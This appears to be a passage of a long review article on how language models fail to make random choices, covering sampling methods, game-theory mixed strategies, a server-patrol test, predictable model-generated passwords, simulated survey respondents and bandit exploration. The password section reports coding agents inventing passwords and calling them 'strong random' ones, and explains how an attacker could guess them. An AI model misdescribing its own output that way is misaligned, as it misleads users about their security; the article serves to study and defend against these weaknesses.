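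4. Read the 16 digits as a binary number and divide it by 65,536, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
5. Convert that number into a draw from the target distribution.

The three-character strings "k7Q" and "A9d" would give 1, 0, 0, because k has a higher code than A, 7 has a lower code than 9, and Q has a lower code than d. In binary, 100 is 4, and 4 divided by 8 is 0.5.

The comparison helps because a preference for a particular character affects both strings equally. Suppose the two characters at a position are independent and come from the same distribution, however lopsided. The first is then as likely to be higher as it is to be lower. If t is the chance of a tie, these two outcomes share the remaining 1 − t equally, and since a tie counts as 0,

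P(digit is 1) = (1 − t) / 2.

If 5% of positions are ties, the probability is 0.475 instead of 0.5. Guo and colleagues accept this small bias because breaking ties at random would require an outside source of randomness. A simpler solution is to skip tied positions and use spare characters instead. This would remove the bias, because when two characters differ, higher and lower are equally likely.

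The assumption of independence matters much more than ties. If a model wrote its second string by replacing each character of the first with the next one in the code, every digit would be 0 before shuffling. Real strings are less extreme but still not independent. Claude's two strings almost never had the same character at the same position, whereas independent strings with the same character frequencies would have matched at about 2% of positions. Claude seems to have made the second string look different from the first.

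Guo and colleagues tested five models on five distributions, with 200 draws at a time. The table shows the results for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They are measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative curves. A perfect generator would average about 0.06.

| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
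| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

By this measure, two strings gave the best result in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. They also helped spread the correct answers to exam questions evenly across the letters. Qwen3.5-9B put 64% of its correct answers at C when only told to spread them evenly, and 38% with one string. With two strings, each letter got between 24% and 26%.

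The comparison with the single-string method is not quite fair. Misaki and Akiba designed that method mainly for choices from a list, and their prompt leaves the model to invent its own calculation, while the two-string prompt spells out each step. Shuffling also matters a lot. When Guo and colleagues recalculated Claude's results from the unshuffled strings, the distance was 0.34, worse than with one string. By one count, 53% of the four-character openings of Claude's strings were repeats, and shuffling reduced that to 5%.

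The models made many mistakes. MiniMax-M2.5 compared its two strings correctly in fewer than a quarter of its responses, but this had little effect on the overall distribution. Other errors were more serious. For one skewed distribution, Claude's distance rose from 0.12 to 0.22 in the last step, when it converted its number into a draw. When Guo and colleagues replaced the models' strings with strings from an ordinary program, the results improved in every case they tested. Claude's distance for the even spread fell to 0.055, about what a perfect generator would give.

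### Accepting or rejecting proposals

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) adapted rejection sampling, a classical technique. A program outside the model proposes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prompt gives the model the target odds, the odds of the proposal and the proposed value, and the model decides whether to accept the value. The program keeps proposing values until the model accepts one.

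The correct chance of accepting a value x is

A(x) = p(x) / (M × q(x)),

where p is the target probability, q is the proposal probability, and M is the largest value of p/q. If the target is 70% for 1 and 30% for 0, M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should always accept 1 and should accept 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Out of 100 proposals, it would accept about 50 ones and 21 zeros, and 50 out of 71 is 70%. Each accepted answer takes 1.4 calls on average at these odds, and at most two at any odds.

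Xiao and colleagues tried 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average gap between the target and the actual share of 1s fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The method also reduced the error of GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, in most cases by more than half.

This is surprising, because accepting a value with probability 43% is itself the kind of random choice that models get wrong. In one published log, Llama calculated an acceptance probability of 1/3, wrote that it had no random number to compare it with, and rejected the value because 1/3 is less than 1/2.

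A model that always chose the likelier of accepting and rejecting would make no random choices itself, but its answers would still improve, entirely because of the outside coin. It would accept every proposal when the target probability was between 1/3 and 2/3, which gives a 50/50 split, and would always return the likelier value otherwise. Its error would average about 14 percentage points across all targets, compared with 25 for always giving the likelier answer.

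An outside coin also reduces the effect of the model's errors. Suppose the target is 70% ones and 30% zeros, which requires the model to accept 43% of the coin's zeros. If it accepts only 33%, the final share of zeros is 25%, so a 10-point error in the acceptance rate shifts the result by about 5 points.

The wording of the prompt also helped, but unreliably. When Xiao and colleagues always proposed 1 instead of tossing a coin, Llama's acceptance rate differed from the correct probability by about 12 points. This error rose to 18 points when they told the model to include M, which it had usually left out. With the same instruction, the full method, which uses the coin, had an error of only 7 points. The practical objection is that a program able to toss a fair coin could make the 70/30 choice itself.

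### Stated probabilities and an outside draw

Another option is to ask the model for probabilities and leave the choice to ordinary software. GPT-4o, for example, could state simple odds almost perfectly but failed to follow them when it made the choices itself. This approach is most useful when nobody has fixed the odds in advance. A game designer might ask a model how likely sun, rain and snow are in an invented country in March. If it answers 50%, 30% and 20%, a program can use those figures to pick each day's weather at random without asking the model again.

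The draws will follow the stated probabilities, but those may be wrong. The model may neglect a base rate, leave out a possible outcome or give figures that do not add up to 100%. Software can catch only the last of these mistakes. The method also needs a list of outcomes, so it works less well for open-ended requests such as a name or the plot of a story. The single-string method can help with such requests. On a benchmark of them, DeepSeek R1 gave more varied answers with the single-string method than with a higher temperature.

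### Should models be able to randomise unaided?

Guo and colleagues argue that a model that has to call a program for a simple random number "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". They compare drawing random numbers to arithmetic, which many researchers think models should be able to do even though calculators exist. Xiao and colleagues add the practical reason that some systems give the model no tools or forbid their use. They agree that an outside sampler is better when one is available.

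People also use tools such as dice to make random choices. They are bad at making up random sequences themselves, and nobody concludes that a referee who tosses a coin doesn't understand chance. *Do Language Models Mix?* cites a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 29% of participants paid a small amount at least once to have a simulated coin decide which of two lotteries they would get. Recognising that a choice should be random, and knowing how to use a coin to make it, is good evidence of understanding.

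The word "unaided" is also misleading. A model that writes a random string depends on the pseudo-random generator in its sampling software, just as a model with a tool depends on the generator behind the tool. But when the model writes the string itself, its biased token probabilities and sometimes faulty arithmetic can distort the result. Guo and colleagues got their own best results from strings that a program had written.

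There is still a good case for training models to put the right probabilities on their answers, because they could then make a 70/30 choice in one token, without a tool or lengthy reasoning. Gu and colleagues mention earlier attempts to train models to match target distributions, but they consider it unclear whether such training can be part of general post-training without losing its effect or weakening other abilities. Until developers solve that problem, the string methods are a reasonable fallback for systems without tools, and a random draw from outside the model is better when tools are available.

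### A procedure for developers

*Do Language Models Mix?* recommends stating the odds when they are known, supplying a randomiser and checking the resulting frequencies. The models in the paper still decided what to do with the number they drew. Developers can also take that decision away from the model, for example when a company wants an AI agent to pick 10% of invoices at random for a full check.

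1. Fix the odds before the draw, as numbers that add up to 1. If the model has to estimate them, it should do so before anyone generates the random number, because otherwise it could adjust the odds to get the result it prefers.
2. Draw one number outside the model, from a generator that keeps running between calls or takes its numbers from the operating system.
3. Turn the number into an action in code. Here, a number below 0.1 means a full check and anything else means normal processing. The model receives the decision as an instruction and carries it out.
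4. Record the odds, the number, the resulting decision and what the agent actually did. Anyone can then recalculate each decision and see whether the agent followed it.
5. Compare the frequencies with the odds. Out of 1,000 invoices, the code should select between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. The audit should also look for repeated series of numbers, since a generator that restarts from the same seed can produce the right total.

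Passwords, encryption keys and other secrets need a cryptographic generator, one whose output an attacker can't feasibly predict. Output with the right frequencies can still be predictable. If a program seeds an ordinary generator from a clock that counts in microseconds, an attacker who knows which second it ran in has only a million seeds to try. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for keys or security tokens, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings. For secrets, the log should record which generator was used and when, but not the random numbers, because anyone who read them could reconstruct the secret.

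## Uses that depend on random choices: opponents, passwords and simulated people

Predictable choices do the most harm when someone else can profit from predicting them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices, and any other fixed choice has the same weakness. The player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with set probabilities. If a player picks each move with probability 1/3, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often, so an opponent gains nothing by studying the player's habits. When both players do this, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

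The best probabilities are often unequal. Suppose a guard can check one of two safes each night and a thief can rob one of them. One safe holds $2,000 and the other $1,000, and the thief gets nothing from a safe the guard checks. If the guard checks the $2,000 safe with probability p, the thief can expect $2,000 × (1 − p) from that safe and $1,000 × p from the other. These amounts are equal when p is 2/3, and the thief then expects about $667 from either safe. With any other p, the thief could expect more than that from one of the safes.

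### A patrol that leaves a server unguarded

Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a similar job. Their prompt described a security agent that had to choose one of four servers to inspect. They told the model to give each server an equal chance, so that an attacker who adapted to the agent's behaviour could not exploit it. They sent this prompt in 1,024 separate calls.

An attack succeeds if the patrol is inspecting a different server at the time. An attacker who knows the patrol's habits will strike the server that it inspects least, and will succeed with probability

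1 − min pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of inspections that go to server i. If the patrol inspects all four equally often, this is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

| Patrol | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that the patrol blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chances | 75% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An attacker who picked a server at random would succeed 75% of the time against any of these patrols, because the four shares always add up to 1. Any success above 75% comes from knowing the pattern. The figures assume the attacker knows it perfectly, but an attacker wouldn't need to watch for long. An even patrol would miss a given server for 20 inspections in a row only 0.3% of the time, so a server missing from the first 20 is probably safe to attack.

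### Working out the odds in a game

The patrol prompt stated the odds, so the models only had to follow them. In a real contest, a player usually has to work out the odds as well. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested both abilities with a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The table shows their prizes, which were never paid out, as multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

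| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays Top | Row gets k, Column gets 1 | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 | Row gets 2, Column gets 1 |

The number k was 2, 4 or 8. To find the equilibrium, suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column can then expect

Left: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

Right: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

These are equal only when p is 1/2. If Row played Top any more often, Column would do better by always playing Right. Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row can expect

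Top: kq + (1 − q)

Bottom: q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q.

These are equal when kq = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/k.

The result is surprising because k affects only Row's prize for Top and Left, yet Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. Raising k changes how Column should play. Most people don't realize this. When the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran the game with people in 2001, 96% of those in Row's position chose Top at k = 8.

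The six models in *Do Language Models Mix?* did much the same. With written reasoning, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8. An opponent who expects this can always play Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5. Row then gets 1 instead of 1.875. With a base prize of $10, Row picks Top for the chance at $80 but takes home $10 instead of an average of $18.75.

When playing as Column, most models correctly played Left less often as k rose from 2 to 4, but hardly changed when k rose to 8. GPT-6 Luna adjusted further, playing Left 34% of the time at k = 4 and 23% at k = 8, though the correct shares are 25% and 12.5%. Nemotron stayed at 47% because it nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first.

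At k = 2, Row should play each action half the time. The models' totals were close to that, but only because half the prompts listed Top first and half listed Bottom first. Each model chose the first-listed action in at least 96% of its replies as Row.

### Knowing the equilibrium and playing one action

The paper also examined a sample of the models' written reasoning at k = 4 and k = 8. All 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 as Column worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that the equilibrium amounted to flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

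This reasoning is easier to defend than it looks. At equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so choosing Top once against an opponent who mixes correctly doesn't lower the model's expected payoff. The prompt also described a one-time game and included no instruction to randomise. But many people may use the same model, and if it resolves the tie in the same way for all of them, an opponent who has played one copy can predict the others, whereas one person's choice of Top doesn't reveal what other people will choose.

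Giving the models a random-number tool helped only some of them. When the prompt stated the odds, all six had used the tool almost every time, but several often did not use it in the game. The table shows how often they requested a random number at k = 4 and k = 8, and the average gap between their choices and the equilibrium, in percentage points. The last column gives the gap that chance alone would produce.

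| Model | Decisions with a random number | Average gap | Exact play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly all | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (k = 8 only) | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19.1 | 1.0 |

Gemini used the tool in every decision at k = 2 and Gemma in 98% of them, so both could use it. They stopped using it when a larger prize made one action look more attractive.

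To measure how much an opponent could gain, the paper used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best fixed action, then calculated what that action would earn against the other half. Against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, the opponent would earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Choosing the odds and following them are therefore separate skills. Nemotron's main problem was choosing the odds. It almost always drew a random number, and it had followed stated odds almost perfectly with the same tool, but as Column it still played far from the equilibrium. Gemma 4 could find the right odds and could follow stated odds with the tool, but it seldom treated the game as one where it needed to randomise. Adding a random-number tool can fix a failure to follow the odds, but the model may still choose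 bad odds or not use the tool.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Older models show the same gap between stating a strategy and playing it. In *The Illusion of Randomness* (2025), Guo, Lv and colleagues found that models correctly gave the equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors, which is to play each move with probability 1/3, but chose some moves more often than others. Vidler and Walsh tested GPT-4o-mini on the same game in *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) and found its choices "not very stochastic".

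West and Potts had Llama-3.1 models play rock-paper-scissors against a program with access to the probabilities the model gave each move. The program always played the move that beat the model's most likely one. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. The base model with 70 billion parameters lost 49% of its rounds and won 34%, while Meta's post-trained version lost 67% and won 17%.

The program wins whenever the model plays its most likely move, so these loss rates show how predictable the models were. A model that chose each move with equal probability would lose a third of the time. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not consistently do so.

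Playing each move equally often isn't always the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used a version in which a tie gives each player 2 points and a win usually gives the winner 3 and the loser 1, but when rock beats scissors, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0. This makes rock more rewarding, so players need to play paper more often to counter it. The equilibrium is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Against someone who plays each move 1/3 of the time, always playing rock would earn an extra third of a point per round on average.

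Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, played one another in this version. In 63 of 126 records of a model's play (50%), the next move depended significantly on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people (40%) in an earlier experiment, and chance could explain the difference between the two shares.

Next, the models played against two simple programs. The first repeated a winning move, and after a loss it switched to the move that had just beaten it. The models finished 14.6 points ahead of it on average, and people finished 6.3 points ahead. The second program repeated a losing move, and after a win it switched to the move it had just beaten. People finished 24.7 points ahead of this program, but the models finished 15.6 points behind it, and DeepSeek R1 finished 52.7 points behind.

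Playing at random with the equilibrium mix would have broken even on average against both programs, because every reply to that mix does equally well. The models' patterns therefore left them worse off against the second program than random play would have. People did better than breaking even by working out how that program behaved, so a mixed strategy is most useful against an opponent who is harder to predict.

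A model that can't see earlier rounds can't fall into patterns such as alternating moves or repeating a winning one. This helps explain why DeepSeek R1 roughly broke even when Misaki and Akiba had it turn random-looking strings into moves. R1 did not see the full history of each 100-round match. The opposing programs did, but they could exploit only an uneven mix of moves.

### A cause inside the network

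In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and examined the internals of three to find out why they depart from equilibrium. Their clearest results are for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. When answering immediately, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

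The researchers applied each model's final output step to its earlier layers to estimate which choice was more likely at each point in the computation. In a set of test prompts, Llama-3-8B was more likely to defect for the first 24 of its 32 layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95% before ending at 39%. Llama-3-70B showed a similar swing but ended at 82%. The researchers could move Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to about 93% by fixing one component of its internal state at a single layer.

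The swing disappeared when the researchers renamed the actions from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", and the larger models then stopped cooperating every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original words trigger a circuit that suppresses equilibrium play, and that the models don't lack competence.

That conclusion fits the prisoner's dilemma, whose equilibrium needs no randomness, but it doesn't explain why models fail to randomize when they should. Adjusting the same component had no reliable effect on matching pennies. In that game, the larger models played each action about half the time, but by switching back and forth. With temperature set to 0, one player sometimes won every round. The researchers also generated 12 games with neutral labels in which the only equilibrium was mixed, meaning that it required random choices, and no model came close to it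 in any game.

### Passwords

Choosing a password resembles a game against an attacker who may get many guesses. Security engineers measure a password's strength by its entropy in bits,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible password. If there are 2ⁿ equally likely passwords, the entropy is n bits. A truly random 16-character password drawn from 70 letters, digits and symbols has about 98 bits, far too many for anyone to find by guessing.

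*Vibe Password Generation*, a report by the security company Irregular, tested models that were new in early 2026. In 50 separate conversations, Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password." The replies included only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. GPT-5.2 started nearly all its passwords with "v", and Gemini 3 Flash started almost half with "K" or "k".

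Strength meters can overrate these passwords because they score the finished password without accounting for how likely the generator was to produce it. They gave one of Claude's about 100 bits of entropy and estimated that it would take centuries to crack. None of Claude's 50 passwords repeated a character, perhaps because a repeated character looks less random. About 16% of random 16-character passwords have no repeats, so getting 50 in a row by chance would be practically impossible.

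Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords at 27 bits by measuring how much the characters varied at each position and adding up the results. This is probably too high, because the method ignores how strongly one character predicts another. If all 2²⁷ passwords were equally likely, only about one in 110,000 samples of 50 would contain a repeat. An attacker also cares more about the most common password than the average one, and guessing the most common one would have been right in 18 of these 50 cases.

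For GPT-5.2, Irregular could estimate a password's strength from the probabilities the model gave each character as it wrote. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, equivalent to roughly a million guesses, when it should have had more than 120. The model gave the fifteenth character, 2, a probability of 99.7%. The estimate is approximate because Irregular saw only the five likeliest options at each step and followed only one response, but small errors would not explain a difference of 100 bits.

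An attacker who steals a file of poorly protected passwords can quickly try a million guesses. A website that limits login attempts would stop such a search, but not a first guess that works more than a third of the time. To make that guess, the attacker would need to know roughly which model wrote the password and what the request said.

Raising the temperature made little difference. Irregular ran its main test at 0.7. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, the most common password still appeared in two of ten attempts. At 0, it appeared in all ten.

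Coding agents can avoid the problem by running a secure generator with a single command, but they don't always do so. Claude Code usually made up the password itself when it ran Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it usually ran a generator if the user asked it to "generate" a password, but not if the user asked it to "suggest" one. OpenAI's Codex sometimes described a password it had made up as a "strong random password". Irregular does not report how often each agent made up passwords.

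Users may not know that an agent has created a password. Irregular found that some agents used a generator when asked to set up a "secure" database server, but could make up a password when the request left out "secure" and mentioned a root user only later. Another agent wrote an access key whose 24 random-looking characters alternated between digits and letters throughout. A key made of random hexadecimal characters would alternate this way about once in 18 million attempts.

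OpenAI's Atlas browser also made up a password when it registered an account on a website. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) points out that autonomous agents will create accounts, so such cases matter even if people never ask a chatbot for a password.

Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of matches, including some in test code and setup instructions. An attacker who suspects that a particular model wrote a service's code could first try the passwords that model generates most often. Irregular advises companies to replace any passwords that a model may have written, and to use technical controls instead of written instructions to make the agent use a secure generator.

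### Survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a persona, such as the race, sex, age, education, income and party of an American adult, and count its reply as one person's answer. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. For each question, 100 personas chose from five possible answers. The total variation distance from real people's answers averaged 0.46, so on average nearly half the simulated answers to a question would have to change to match the survey.

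Jang and colleagues then ran 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times each. For 57% of the pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, and for 80% it gave one answer more than nine times out of ten.

A real person would also tend to give the same answer if asked again, so consistency alone is not a fault. But a persona with six characteristics describes many people, who often disagree. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another support a policy. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, simulated support will be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. If the groups are the same size, overall support will be 50%, close to the true 45%, but the gap between the groups will be 100 points instead of 30. If true support were 60% in both groups, simulated support would be 100%.

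Choosing better personas didn't help. When Jang and colleagues copied the characteristics of people who had answered each question, the error was 0.48. Asking GPT-4o, without personas, to state how the whole population would answer reduced the error to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where this method worked worst, its error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for personas.

A simulation needs more than a description of the population if each person's answer affects what they do next. For such cases, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also came closer to those in the real survey, so the extra variation wasn't just noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt didn't help.

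Jang and colleagues warn that simulated societies may also miss rare behaviour. If each of 1,000 bank customers has a 5% chance of withdrawing their savings after hearing a rumour, about 50 should do so. But if a model always gives each customer's most likely response, nobody will, and the simulation will never show the effect of 50 people withdrawing their savings at once.

A model can also match an average from human experiments for the wrong reasons. In the matching-pennies game, models with written reasoning chose Top about as often as people did at k = 8. But *Do Language Models Mix?* also tested Qwen3.8 without reasoning, and with a base prize of $100 it chose Top only 67% of the time. The model's resemblance to people therefore depended on a setting that the researcher controlled.

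### Exam answers and invented people

Predictable choices can also spoil material that models write for other people. Zhao and colleagues found that C was the correct answer to more than half of the medical exam questions written by GPT-OSS-120B, and Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models also strongly favoured C when writing multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the options in software afterwards removes the pattern, provided that no option refers to another by its letter.

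The same problem affects invented people. Zhao and colleagues had six models write descriptions of people for an image generator, and gave them US census figures for the share who should be men and the share who should belong to each ethnic group. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions in separate calls.

| Model | Men | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
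| Target | 49.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 41.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.4% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.3% | 57.2% | 27.1% | 10.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 70.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 51.3% | 42.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 15.6% | 29.1% | 0.0% |

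The models were biased in different ways, and they did not simply choose the largest group every time, as they often do with plain odds. GPT-4o described three men for every woman, while Llama 4 Scout described almost no men. GPT-4o left out Hispanic people, and Llama 4 Scout included more than twice the target share. Qwen3 came closest to the ethnicity targets but still described far too few men. But all six models nearly or completely left out the smallest group.

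Zhao and colleagues checked each characteristic separately, but correct totals would not guarantee a realistic set of people. A model could describe the right numbers of men and Asian people and still make every Asian person a man. Software can avoid both wrong totals and unrealistic combinations by drawing each person's characteristics before the model writes the description. If two characteristics are related in the real population, the software should draw them from their joint distribution.

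## Agents that must explore

An agent may need to vary its choices to learn, even when nobody is trying to predict them. Suppose a coding agent can send each bug to one of two debugging tools and doesn't know which works more often. Each attempt provides evidence only about the tool it used. If the agent always uses the tool with the better record, it may never discover that the other one is better, but if it keeps comparing them forever, it sends too many bugs to the worse tool.

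Researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In the simplest version, each option has a fixed but unknown success rate, and the agent sees a result only for the option it chooses. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected number of successes lost by not always choosing the best option. If two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, each choice of the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret.

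### Four ways to choose

The greedy method tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the best average so far. Epsilon-greedy does the same most of the time, but with a small probability, ε, it picks an option at random. Every option therefore keeps some chance of being chosen, but the random choices continue long after the best option is clear.

The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus to each option's average that is larger for options the agent has tested less:

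score = average + c × √(ln t / n).

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that option, t is the total number of tries across all options, and c sets the size of the bonus. The agent chooses the option with the highest score. An option's bonus shrinks when the agent tries it and slowly grows while the agent tries others, so the agent eventually tries every option again.

Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option and updates it after each result. In each round, it draws one plausible rate per option at random and chooses the option with the highest draw. An option with few tries has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw even if its average is low.

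Suppose option A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and option B in 1 of 2.

| Method | Comparison | Next choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Averages of 60% and 50% | A |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | The same averages, with a random pick 10% of the time | A 95%, B 5% |
| UCB, c = 1 | Scores of 1.10 and 1.61 | B |
| Thompson sampling, every rate equally likely at first | One random draw for each option | A 62%, B 38% |

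Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling need random numbers, but UCB doesn't. Given the same record of past choices and rewards, UCB always makes the same next choice, apart from ties, and it explores well. An agent that can't choose randomly could therefore still explore well, and an agent that explores badly may have some other problem.

### How early luck can settle a choice

Consider a greedy agent with two options that succeed 60% and 50% of the time. It tries each one once.

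| Result of the first tries | Probability | What the greedy agent does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better succeeds, worse fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Always chooses the better option |
| Better fails, worse succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Always chooses the worse option |
| Both succeed | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Could settle on either |
| Both fail | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Always chooses whichever succeeds next |

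In the second row, the better option's average stays at 0 because the agent never tries it again. The worse option has one success, so its average can fall but never reach 0. More rounds therefore don't correct the mistake. If the agent breaks ties at random, the case where both options fail adds 9 percentage points to the chance of settling on the worse option, bringing it to at least 29%. The loss is then about 5 successes over 50 rounds and about 100 over 1,000.

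### Language models that stop testing

The best-known early experiments are in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), which gave three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, a choice of five buttons. One button succeeded 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. With the plainest prompt, there were 5 runs out of 10 in which GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds. The greedy method failed this way in 48% of runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%.

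Only GPT-4 worked well on this problem, and only with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, summarized how many times each button had been tried and its average result, and repeatedly told it to reason step by step. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary with a raw list of results, about 5 of 40 longer runs failed, compared with 1 of 40 with the summary.

Newer models can still settle on one option too early, even when given a summary of past results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model sent 50 simple arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two simulated peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt listed each peer's record and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might need more testing. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually sent nearly all the questions to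 one peer, which in some runs was the less accurate one.

The strongest evidence that the models explored badly is that they sent nearly all their questions to one peer, whereas UCB kept trying both. Choosing the worse peer in some runs is weaker evidence, because even an agent that asked each peer 25 questions would find the worse one ahead about 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B also often sent nearly everything to peer A when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. The prompt listed A first, so a preference for the first option may have contributed, but a model that responded sensibly to the results would have overcome it.

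### Whether a lack of randomness is the cause

A model might know how often to try each option but fail to choose at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for a probability for each button and having software make the draw. GPT-4 no longer abandoned the best button, but it spread its presses too evenly. The least-used button got 8% to 10% of the presses, compared with about 4% under UCB, and this share did not fall in longer runs. Having software make the draw wasn't enough, because GPT-4's probabilities were poor. The one successful combination ran at temperature 0, so it didn't depend on random sampling.

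Choi and colleagues found further evidence in a version where one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted a run as locked in if Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| What Qwen2.5-7B received | Runs locked onto the worse peer |
| --- | --- |
| The two records | 50% |
| The records and the UCB formula | 23% |
| The records and UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

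The calculator solved the problem without random numbers because the upper confidence bound (UCB) method doesn't need them. The model could use UCB scores when it was given them, but it often failed to calculate them itself, even when it had the formula.

Adding randomness can still help an agent that has no better way to explore. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a problem with the same success rates as the button experiment. In 85% of runs at temperature 1, the model never chose the best option in the second half. No run at temperature 1.5 had this problem, though the model chose the best option only 68% of the time overall, compared with 82% for UCB.

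Psychologists distinguish random exploration, in which choices vary by chance, from directed exploration, in which someone deliberately picks an option because they know little about it. People use both, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) found that their choices varied more when they had more rounds left to use what they learned. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated both kinds in people and in models including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. When the models reasoned in writing and chose between two options with fixed average rewards, they explored similarly to people. When there were four options and their average rewards drifted, the models fell short mainly in directed exploration, which doesn't depend on random choice.

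### Misjudging what is uncertain

An agent also explores badly if it can't tell which observation would teach it the most. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from the ability to use evidence. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the 90% button. Only the final answer is scored, so the player gives up no reward by gathering better evidence.

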